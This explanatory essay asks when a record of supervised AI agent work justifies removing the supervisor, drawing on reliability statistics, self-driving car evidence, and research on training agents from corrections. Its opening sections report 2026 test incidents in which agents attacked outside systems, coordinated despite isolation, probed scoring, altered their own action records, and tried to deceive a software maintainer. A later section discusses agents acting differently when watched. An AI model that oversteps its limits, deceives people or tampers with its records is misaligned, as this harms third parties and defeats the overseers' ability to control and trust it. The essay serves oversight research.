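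In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway and about 700 joined the attack. Fortune (2026) initially reported that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible.

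Working together, the agents achieved things that none could have done alone, so a company that runs many unattended agents can't assess the risk by studying only one. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it checked for them. Anyone who replaces live supervision with a later review depends on such records, so the agents must not be able to change them.

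Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had kept pursuing their task despite possible harm. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no coordination between agents.

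The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody corrected the false premise in the instructions during that time, although a short message might have been enough. When Anthropic reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the model stopped once it had unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet, but weaker hints made little difference. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not notice it in the records until August.

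The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a third case. Agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 test runs, taking 19 actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

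That maintainer was involved only through the software project and had no connection with the test. AISI's own staff noticed the activity through general security monitoring on July 28, three days after it began, and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended "on human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier. If the agent's operator removes its supervisor and other organisations remove the people who receive its work, there may be nobody left to notice such activity.

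These incidents don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The agents were working on cybersecurity challenges, often with the usual safeguards switched off, and some of the tasks were impossible or nearly so. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely it is in other settings. The incidents are weaker evidence about an agent that can only pay small refunds than about agents with open internet access and a goal they can't reach by permitted means. Plenty of office work could put an agent in the second position.

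Newer models have done better on tests based on these events. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. These are large improvements, but the developers already knew what to look for. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests hadn't warned of misconduct this serious, and thinks they probably still have gaps.

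### What better models will fix

The shortfall in finished work is the part most likely to shrink simply because models improve. Each new model completes more projects, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen so quickly that 41.3% may soon be out of date. Progress on tasks that depend on judgment could take longer because developers have no easy way to reward good answers. Capability also isn't the only limit, since users often give agents less autonomy than the agents can handle.

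Consistency improves with capability too, but less evenly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was more reliable than the company's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Extra reasoning raised Carbon's score for getting everything right from 63.1% to 80.5%, but added only about three points on visual questions. A shop can therefore make its agent somewhat more reliable by letting it reason for longer, but this will do little if the agent can't see the crack in a kettle.

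Conduct doesn't follow from capability in the same way. In Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5 stopped its attack as soon as it worked out that its surroundings were real, while Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that its own were real. That may have been chance, because the research model carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. Even so, Anthropic attributes the better behaviour of its newer models to training changes that targeted the problem, not to their greater capability.

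Recovery from errors could matter more than any of these. Ord's original model assumes that a single failed step ends the attempt. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time. If it can't repair any mistakes, it will finish the task about 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, it will finish about 90% of the time. By the formula, that makes its time horizon ten times longer. A supervisor who catches half of the mistakes that would end the attempt doubles the horizon, so supervision and self-correction can partly replace each other.

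But recovering from errors takes persistence, which contributed to the 2026 incidents. It is useful for an agent to try another method after a payment error, but one that keeps trying after every permitted method has failed may use one its owner would have forbidden. AISI says its agent kept searching for a way through, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. Agents trained to recover from errors therefore also need to be trained to give up and report that they are stuck.

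An agent also can't undo some mistakes by itself. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, it can notice and try again with no harm done. If it sends $400 instead of $40, it can only ask the customer to return the money. The shop could let the agent correct its own mistakes in the earlier steps and still have an employee check the amount, or the payment software enforce a fixed limit, before the money is sent.

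## When a record of supervised work justifies removing the supervisor

Every scheme that lets agents earn their independence relies on a record of good work. The scheme for self-driving laboratories typically requires hundreds of incident-free operations, and the Cloud Security Alliance requires more than 99% accuracy. The rarer the errors must be, the longer the record has to be, and for rare, serious errors it has to be very long. A more basic problem is that a supervised record shows how well the agent and the supervisor did together.

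### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a serious error with probability *p* on each run, and that the runs are independent, so an error on one makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of *n* runs in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

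Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the agent's error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 error-free refunds, and 1% after 300. Likewise, a few hundred incident-free operations in a laboratory can't rule out an accident every few hundred operations. A shop that wants serious errors in fewer than one refund in 100,000 needs about 300,000 error-free refunds. That takes ten months at 1,000 refunds a day, and more than 16 years at 50 a day. If the agent makes a single error, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

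*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the agent is safe. To calculate that probability, the owner would also need an estimate of how likely the agent was to be safe before the test began.

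Agents that are good enough can also fail the test. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 100,000 runs has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without an error, and even one ten times better will fail about a quarter of the time. An owner who insists on this much evidence will therefore keep some supervisors the shop doesn't need.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how many miles a developer would need to drive its cars to compare them with human drivers at 95% confidence.

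| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

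A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before release, at least when it comes to deaths.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is now close to 275 million miles, the smallest of the figures for deaths. It had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and in September Waymo (2026) put its total at 270 million autonomous miles. The 275-million-mile threshold applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. In that combined category, it reports 94% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 47 fewer. A difference that large takes far fewer miles to detect than one of 20%. But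 Waymo drove these miles after it had removed the drivers, so they could not have been its reason for removing them.

Civil aviation faced this problem decades ago. Regulators want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without one to demonstrate that. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western regulators accept evidence that the manufacturer followed good development practices, rather than asking for statistical proof that software and other complex designs are free of dangerous faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing, but the systems it judges this way usually have less extreme targets.

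### What a good supervisor hides

Suppose an agent makes serious errors at a rate *f* and its supervisor catches a share *c* of them. Errors get through at a rate of *f*(1 − *c*). If the owner removes the supervisor, they get through at the full rate *f*, so the number of errors that do harm is multiplied by:

1/(1 − *c*)

In one experiment, people supervising agents caught only 13.6% of harmful errors. Removing supervisors like these would multiply the harmful errors that get through by 1/0.864, or about 1.16. Removing a supervisor who catches 90% would multiply them by 10. If a shop with such a supervisor let through one bad refund in 100,000, it would let through one in 10,000 without her. If the shop judged the agent only by the refunds that went out, it would need about three million clean ones, rather than 300,000, before it could trust the agent alone to keep bad refunds to one in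 100,000.

An outcome record is least informative about the agent when the supervisor is good. When the supervisor is poor, the record is a fair guide to the agent, and removing the supervisor does little harm. An organization that records only outcomes cannot tell which situation it is in.

The first remedy is to count every intervention as a failure by the agent. But the log doesn't include errors the supervisor misses. If an employee corrects nine refunds in 10,000 and catches 90% of errors, the agent made ten errors and one got through. If she catches 13.6%, the agent made about 66 and 57 got through. The log would be the same in both cases. The shop can estimate her catch rate by planting errors, as Weber and Taneja recommend, or by having someone else carefully recheck a random sample.

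Counting every intervention can also make an agent look worse than it is, since employees sometimes change refunds that were already right. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the example of a car that brakes and avoids an accident, where the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. To judge whether an intervention was needed, someone has to work out what would have happened without it.

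*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with a trained operator behind the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo ran the recorded sensor data through the software the car had been using to simulate what the car would have done over the next few seconds. If its simulated path crossed the recorded path of another road user, Waymo simulated that person's response too, because a driver following a slowing car, for example, would probably have braked. Waymo used the 2019 software throughout. A newer version would have done better on these events partly because engineers had used them to improve it.

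More than 99.9% of the takeovers prevented no contact. Without the others, there would have been 29 contacts in addition to the 18 that happened (the 18 include any from 65,000 driverless miles). If the simulations are right, operators prevented about 62% of the contacts that would otherwise have happened. This share varies widely by type of crash. The table gives the share for each type, calculated from Waymo's counts.

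| Type of contact | Happened | Prevented, according to simulation | Share caught | Multiplier without the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 12.5% | 1.1 |
| Angled, where one vehicle turns or drives across another's path | 1 | 14 | 93% | 15 |
| All types | 18 | 29 | 62% | 2.6 |

An operator can do little about a car that hits hers from behind at a red light, but she can often brake when someone turns in front of her. Without an operator, these cars would have had almost as many angled crashes as rear-end ones, but anyone who looked only at real contacts would have thought angled crashes were hardly a problem. The numbers are small, so the exact multipliers are uncertain.

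Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as informative but not definitive, because their results depend on how Waymo models other people's reactions. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company says that neither simulation nor driving alone gives it enough information to judge whether a car is ready.

A refund is easier to replay in some ways, because the shop can run the agent again on the same messages in a copy of the payment system where no money moves. The agent may act differently each time, so the shop should repeat the case and note how often it goes wrong. Long conversations are harder to replay, because the customer would have replied differently to the agent than to the employee who took over, so someone has to guess what the customer would have written.

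Replays also require detailed records. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that stores the software version, inputs and conditions for every decision, so that someone can later sort the failures into false alarms and missed dangers. They find that a log that counts failures without separating these types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when its user tries to be cautious. A shop that records only "employee intervened" has this problem because it can't tell an unnecessary correction from one that saved $5,000.

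### When the past stops being a guide

Even an accurate count of the agent's own errors is useful only if future runs resemble past ones. Upgrades are the most common reason they don't. A shop that needs ten months of error-free refunds will probably switch to a newer model before then. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an owner can still rely on the old record after a change by showing that the change made the system no worse. If the system improved, the old record overstates its failure rate. But they also warn that with machine learning nobody can assume that a repair lowers the failure rate, and that the rate may just go up and down over a series of repairs.

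A new kind of task can cause the same problem even when the agent hasn't changed. Bishop and colleagues point out that summer driving is a poor basis for predictions about winter driving, and that one test car can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will operate. Organizations tend to make this worse by giving the agent the easy cases first.

The rule of three also assumes that outcomes are independent, which is doubtful when one model handles every case. Suppose refunds come in batches of 100, and the refunds in each batch are so alike that the agent gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Then 300,000 refunds count as only 3,000 independent tests, and the bound is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what a cautious assessor should conclude when outcomes may be linked. In some cases, further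 clean runs eventually reduce confidence in the software, because a very long streak may be a sign that the outcomes are linked. This doesn't happen if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults.

The hardest case is an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching. Anthropic's reruns of the Claude Mythos 5 incident showed that a model's beliefs about its surroundings can affect what it does. An agent that took more care whenever it expected a reviewer would have a clean record only while the review lasted. A longer supervised record wouldn't reveal the difference, because it would contain no unwatched runs. The shop could get some by letting a random sample of small refunds through without approval and checking them afterwards, provided that nothing in the agent's instructions or tools reveals which ones they are.

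Deception isn't the only possible cause. An agent whose instructions mention an approver may reasonably leave a difficult judgment to her, and if the shop removes her without changing the instructions, nobody will make that judgment.

### Why stages help

If an owner can't prove in advance that an agent is safe, they can either keep it supervised or limit how much harm it can do while the evidence builds up. Kalra and Paddock recommended the second approach for self-driving cars, through pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Aviation regulators do something similar when they let twin-engine aircraft fly farther from an airport as engine failures become rarer.

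By the rule of three, an agent with *n* clean runs should make at most about 3*m*/*n* serious errors on average in its next *m* runs. After 10,000 clean refunds, the shop could let the agent pay the next 1,000 alone and expect at most 0.3 serious errors. If the payment software blocks refunds above $100, the expected loss is at most $30. If the shop instead handed over the next million refunds at once, it might have 300 serious errors.

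A limit on each payment also reduces the evidence the shop needs before it removes the reviewer. Suppose it costs $2 to have an employee review a refund, and a wrong refund can't cost more than $100. Even a perfect reviewer costs more than she saves once the error rate is below 2%, and the shop can establish that with about 150 error-free refunds. If a mistake could cost $1 million, the error rate would have to be below one in 500,000, and establishing that would take about 1.5 million error-free runs. This counts only money, and a shop may also care about the customer it has wrongly refused. But it explains why one agent might be ready to work alone after a week, while another that is equally reliable should be supervised for years.

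Bishop and colleagues developed a more careful version of the argument. Instead of asking whether a system's failure rate is low enough for good, they ask how likely the system is to get through its next period of use without an accident. They start with a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all. This has to come from other evidence, such as the quality of the development work. If the system does have a fault, it fails at some unknown rate *q* on each run. After a clean record, the probability of a clean next period is:

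[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(past + future)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^past]

Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses whichever value gives the worst result. That value is low enough for a faulty system to have passed the test by luck, but high enough for it to fail soon afterwards. For an agent with 1,000 clean runs and an 82% prior probability of being free of faults, the worst case is a fault that causes an error about once in 1,340 runs. Such a fault would leave the first 1,000 runs clean almost half the time. Even with this value of *q*, the probability that the agent's next 1,000 runs will also be clean is 95%.

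The result depends only on *P* and on how long the next period is relative to the record. The table shows the *P* needed for 95% confidence.

| Length of the next period | Prior probability of no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 1/25 of the record | 7% |
| 1/5 of the record | 50% |
| Same as the record | 82% |
| 5 times the record | 92% |
| 100 times the record | 95% |

An owner who extends use in small steps needs to assume very little beforehand. But to be confident about a period a hundred times as long as the record, the owner has to rely almost entirely on what they already believed.

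"Length" here means the amount of use, not calendar time. With a *P* of 92%, a year without an accident justifies five more years of operation for a fleet of constant size. If the fleet grows because a factory adds cars at a steady rate, Bishop and colleagues calculate that the same year justifies only about 1.45 more, since a larger fleet uses up the allowance faster. They also calculate that if a factory doubles its output after five years, the remaining allowance drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

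The use of a software agent can grow far more abruptly than a fleet of cars. Suppose a refund agent has handled 100,000 cases cleanly in one shop, and that record justifies another 500,000 without supervision. If its developer sells it to 1,000 shops that each process 500 refunds a day, it will reach that limit on the first day. A promotion rule based on the number of weeks, as the Cloud Security Alliance's partly is, doesn't account for such a jump in volume.

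Several of the method's limits affect AI agents badly. Bishop and colleagues think a simple system in a controlled setting, such as a truck in a mine, could plausibly have a substantial chance of containing no dangerous fault, but not a car that has to cope with any public road. A language model that reads customers' messages is more like the car. But an owner could sensibly apply the method to large losses, even though the agent makes small mistakes all the time, because the payment software that blocks refunds above $100 is more like the truck. For complex systems, they suggest replacing "no fault" with "a failure rate below some tiny value", but this works only for short periods unless developers keep adding other evidence. A single accident also removes all the confidence the method has built up.

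The starting probability can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly safety assessments made before operation can fail. Their earlier paper mentions the first Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly despite costly development and checking. Stages limit the damage from such misjudgments but don't remove it, and whoever uses the system during the first stage faces a risk that nobody has measured yet.

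### The cost of waiting

Keeping a supervisor, or keeping a system out of use, can do harm too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves, describes two of the 500 scenarios they modelled to estimate that harm for self-driving cars. In one, Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they save 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but by 2070 they save only 580,000 lives.

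Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release also did better than a compromise in which regulators wait until the cars are 75% safer.

The results depend on several assumptions, which Kalra and Groves (2017) vary in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*: how widely people adopt the cars, how much more they travel, how safe the cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade cars already on the road. The case for early release depends largely on cars improving faster when they drive more miles. If developers could learn as much from simulation and from test fleets with safety drivers, waiting would cause fewer additional deaths.

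Kalra herself raised the possibility of a backlash. People tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from other people, and one crash by a fairly safe car could stop the industry, which might lead to more deaths than any delay would. She thought the best time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". When RAND published the work, her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced it.

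The policy is also hard to apply, because a regulator who wants to release cars as soon as they are 10% safer has to know when that is. The formula from Kalra's earlier work with Paddock implies that it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show that the cars cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers do. RAND's article acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. In practice, a regulator would have to release the cars on weaker evidence, such as their rates of minor crashes, and accept that some might turn out to be more dangerous than human drivers.

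For AI agents, the strength of the argument depends on what they would replace. If patients are dying because nobody has time to read their scans, a two-year delay may lead to more deaths than the agent's mistakes would. If a shop keeps an employee on refunds for two years longer than necessary, it pays her wages for that time and its customers wait a little longer. Supervision also slows an agent's learning less than it slows a car's. A carmaker has to pay a safety driver for every test mile, so it collects few miles, whereas many users of agents already check the work themselves. A developer can therefore gather millions of runs without removing the supervisor.

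## How supervisors' corrections help agents replace them

Supervised runs can help improve an agent as well as measure it. When a shop employee changes an agent's proposed refund from $400 to $40, she protects the shop's money and shows what the agent should have done. If the agent's developer trains the next version on enough of these corrections, the employee will have fewer to make, and eventually the shop may not need her to check refunds.

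### From a correction to a training example

For the refund agent, the process would go like this:

1. The agent reads the customer's message, finds the order and proposes a refund of $400.
2. The employee sees that the kettle cost $40 and corrects the amount.
3. The software stores what the agent had in front of it, what it proposed and what she did instead.
4. The developer collects many such records, removes the unreliable ones and trains the model until $40 becomes its most likely answer in that situation.
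5. The new version starts work, and the employee corrects the mistakes it still makes.

The record is more useful if the supervisor does more than block the payment. A rejection shows only that the $400 refund was wrong, while a corrected amount also shows what the refund should have been. A written reason, such as "you refunded the whole order, but only the kettle was broken", could also help the agent with other orders.

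### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

A developer could instead train the agent on recordings of employees who handle refunds well. But good employees rarely open the wrong order, so the recordings don't show how to recover from that mistake. An agent that opens the wrong order is then in a situation its training didn't cover, and is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how quickly such mistakes can build up. Suppose an agent learns by copying an expert and makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert would have met. Over a task of *T* steps, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes on average, because each one may lead it further from anything it has seen. Their alternative, called DAgger (short for Dataset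 Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert does the task, and the developer trains the agent to copy the expert.
2. The agent does the task, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the agent reaches.
3. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier ones and retrains the agent.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, then keep the version that performs best.

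With DAgger, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, instead of *T*². For a 20-step task and a 1% error rate, that means about 0.2 mistakes instead of up to 4, provided the agent can get its error rate down to 1% in the situations its own actions lead to.

This advantage depends on whether someone can repair a mistake. In Ross and colleagues' analysis, the agent's total extra cost is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Looking up the wrong order adds only a step or two, so *u* is small. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying.

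Ordinary supervision provides less than DAgger requires. DAgger's expert gives an answer at every step, but an employee usually acts only when she notices a problem, and the log treats everything else as correct. If she also approves each action before it takes effect, the agent never faces the results of its own mistakes, so the log lacks the situations the agent would encounter without her. Ross and colleagues let the expert control some steps early on, but that share has to shrink toward zero. A shop could do something similar by letting the agent finish cases in a copy of the payment system and asking the employee to mark the whole run.

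### Corrections from other AI systems

Several recent projects train language-model agents in this way, mostly with a stronger AI model as the expert. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small coding agents. At each turn, either the agent or the expert acted, chosen at random, and the expert acted less often as training went on. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems, the agents solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best other training method.

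In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, a 2025 paper on coding agents, the expert takes over at a random point in the agent's run and finishes the job. A human supervisor takes over when something looks wrong, so her corrections cover many of the mistakes that are easy to see but few of those that look fine.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, tested whether explaining corrections helps agents learn. Their agents shopped online or handled airline and retail customers, which is close to the refund agent's work. An expert model assessed every turn and, for each mistake, wrote a critique and a better action. Agents trained on both succeeded 8.4 percentage points more often, on average, than agents trained on the corrected actions alone. Training on critiques alone also worked better than training on corrected actions alone,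 for every model and both kinds of task.

The critiques were better when the expert knew things the agent didn't, such as the right answer or what the customer wanted. When the expert lacked that information, the trained agents' success rate fell by about 7.5 points. The largest model even improved by learning from its own critiques, as long as it could see this information while writing them. An employee may therefore be able to teach an agent more capable than she is if she knows, for example, that the shop always refunds a certain customer or that a batch of kettles was faulty.

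Before training, the agents' success rates in the shopping test ranged from 24% to 43%. Training them to copy the expert reduced these rates to between 15% and 19%, because they kept searching for products until they ran out of turns. In theory, agents should learn better from corrections than from copying, but this is not always so. In the airline and retail test, two of the three models did better by copying than by learning from critiques and corrections.

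### Corrections from people

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb in which 40 customer support workers judged AI-written replies as they worked. They chose between two replies, explained whether they would use one, rated the documents behind it and pointed out missing information. Each worker did this for about 11 cases a day without becoming less productive. The system cut the time Airbnb needed to update its models from three months to weeks. The new models scored 8.4% higher for helpfulness, and the rate at which workers used the replies rose by 4.5%. Labels that people produced separately from live work gave about 60% of the gain in helpfulness, so most of that gain did not depend on live supervision.

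In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding assistant at the Chinese company Tencent without asking its programmers for feedback. They used the code that programmers left in place after accepting, editing or ignoring a suggestion. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% in five months, and rose by a similar amount among users outside the company. The assistant completes short pieces of code, so the result may not apply to agents that work through many steps. Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's final version may be a quick workaround, which the assistant would then learn to imitate.

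A fall in corrections can also mean that an agent is attempting less. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the software company Cursor trains its code-suggestion model on users' decisions. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when a user rejects one, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when *p* is lower.

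The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model had become less annoying, but it wasn't doing noticeably more of the work. A refund agent could likewise halve the corrections it receives by passing more cases to the employee.

Much of the feedback people give is also hard to use. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) reports that an internal chatbot at the chipmaker NVIDIA received 495 negative ratings, of which only about 8% involved the two types of error that the developers chose to fix. Giving a thumbs-down takes the user no effort, but someone still has to find out what went wrong.

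### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model in which supervision helps bring about its own end. It compares what it costs for an agent to do a task with what it costs for a person to check the result:

cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to check = wage × delay / experience

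"Knowledge" includes public information and a company's private data. "Delay" is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, which is seconds for code that won't run and years for a bad investment. More computing power and knowledge make agents cheaper, while experience makes checking cheaper because an expert can often see where a mistake will lead without waiting for the result. But people gain experience slowly, and experts may charge more for their time.

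A company automates a task when an agent costs less than an employee's wage, and it can check the agent's work when checking fits its budget. These two conditions divide tasks into four kinds, shown here with examples from the shop.

| | The shop can afford to check | The shop can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent is cheaper** | Refunds for broken kettles | Small payments meant to keep customers loyal for years |
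| **An employee is cheaper** | Repairing a kettle by hand | Deciding whether to open a second shop |

The loyalty payments are in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". The agent can make them cheaply, and by the time anyone knows whether they worked, it will have made thousands more. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply enough minus the share that people can afford to check. This gap is only a rough guide to the danger. If agents could do half of all tasks and people could check only the other half, the gap would be zero even though nobody could check anything the agents did.

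### The Codifier's Curse and the Missing Junior Loop

The "Codifier's Curse" is that experts who check an agent's work also produce the data that automates their own. In the model, knowledge grows according to:

growth in knowledge = δ × knowledge × (*T*nm + *T*m) + β*T*nm

*T*m is the time people spend on work that software can measure, and *T*nm is the time they spend on work it can't yet measure, including steering and checking agents. The part of the equation with δ represents ordinary research, which builds on existing knowledge. The extraction term, β*T*nm, represents what agents learn from the people who check them, and β is the share of that checking the software captures.

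Experts could try to protect themselves by refusing to explain their corrections. Catalini and colleagues think this would fail, because each expert earns a wage now, and if one withholds the knowledge, someone else will supply it. A clerk who carefully explains her corrections may be helping to automate refunds in thousands of shops, but if she stopped, the developer could still learn from clerks in the other shops.

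The "Missing Junior Loop" reduces the supply of people who can check. Beginners learn to judge refunds by handling easy ones, which are also the first that a shop gives to its agent. In the simple version of the model, experience *S* changes according to:

change in experience = *T*m + *T*sim − *dS*

*T*sim is time spent on simulated practice, and *d* is the rate at which people's experience fades or goes out of date. When agents take over the measurable work, *T*m falls, and people's experience falls too unless they practise more.

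Suppose the refund agent can initially do the easiest 50% of the shop's tasks for less than an employee's wage, and the staff can check the easiest 60%. The share of their time the staff spend checking the agent's work equals the agent's share of the tasks, and they spend the rest doing the remaining tasks themselves. Computing power stays the same and there is no research, so the agent improves only through extraction. With β at 0.1, it would gain ten percentage points a year if the staff did nothing but check. The share of tasks the staff can check is proportional to their experience, which starts at 2, grows by 1 with a year of full-time work, and fades by a quarter each year.

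| Year | Agent can do | Staff's experience | Staff can check | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 60% | −10 |
| 1 | 55% | 2.00 | 60% | −5 |
| 2 | 61% | 1.95 | 59% | 2 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.86 | 56% | 11 |
| 4 | 73% | 1.73 | 52% | 21 |
| 5 | 81% | 1.56 | 47% | 34 |

By the second year the agent can do more than the staff can check, even though nobody has bought a better model. If the staff split their time equally between checking and handling real or simulated cases, they could still check 60% after five years. The agent would reach 75%, so the gap would be 15 percentage points instead of 34.

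Catalini and colleagues expect companies to keep using agents for work that people can't check, because the companies get the savings while other people bear much of the damage. They estimate the amount of harmful work by multiplying the number of agents at work by the share of that work nobody can check and by the share that departs from what people wanted. If 40% of the work goes unchecked and 10% of that departs from what people wanted, 4% of all the work is harmful but looks fine. In this account, supervision can end because checking has become too expensive, whether or not the agents are reliable.

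### Does the model hold up?

The example depends heavily on β, for which I chose a convenient value.

With β at 0.01, the agent could do 53% of the tasks after five years and the staff could still check 59%, so no gap would open. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is a theoretical paper and doesn't measure β. Catalini and colleagues also leave extraction out of their core model, treating it as an extension to keep the mathematics manageable.

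The extraction term counts hours of checking, regardless of who does it or how well. A careless click therefore adds as much knowledge as a careful explanation, even if it is the thousandth correction of the same misread receipt. Airbnb's experience suggests that examples vary in usefulness, since its filters removed 34.5% of them before they reached the model that writes replies. In the equation, ordinary research speeds up as knowledge grows but extraction doesn't, so extraction should matter less over time. It probably matters most for things nobody has written down, such as a shop's habits with its regular customers.

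The equation for experience assumes that people learn nothing by checking. If checking taught them as much as doing the work, the staff in the example would become more experienced every year. They probably learn something from checking, but less than from doing the work, and less still if they approve most cases without much thought.

Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, mainly in those where AI replaced work instead of assisting with it. This is some evidence that fits the start of the Missing Junior Loop, but it will take years to find out whether companies end up with fewer people who can check an agent's work. Simulated practice may not fully solve the problem, because an agent can also learn any task that software can simulate perfectly.

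### Progress without supervisors

Agents can also learn from tasks that software grades. A coding agent can attempt a problem thousands of times, with a set of tests to check whether each attempt succeeded. If most progress comes from this kind of training, the Codifier's Curse explains only a small part of it.

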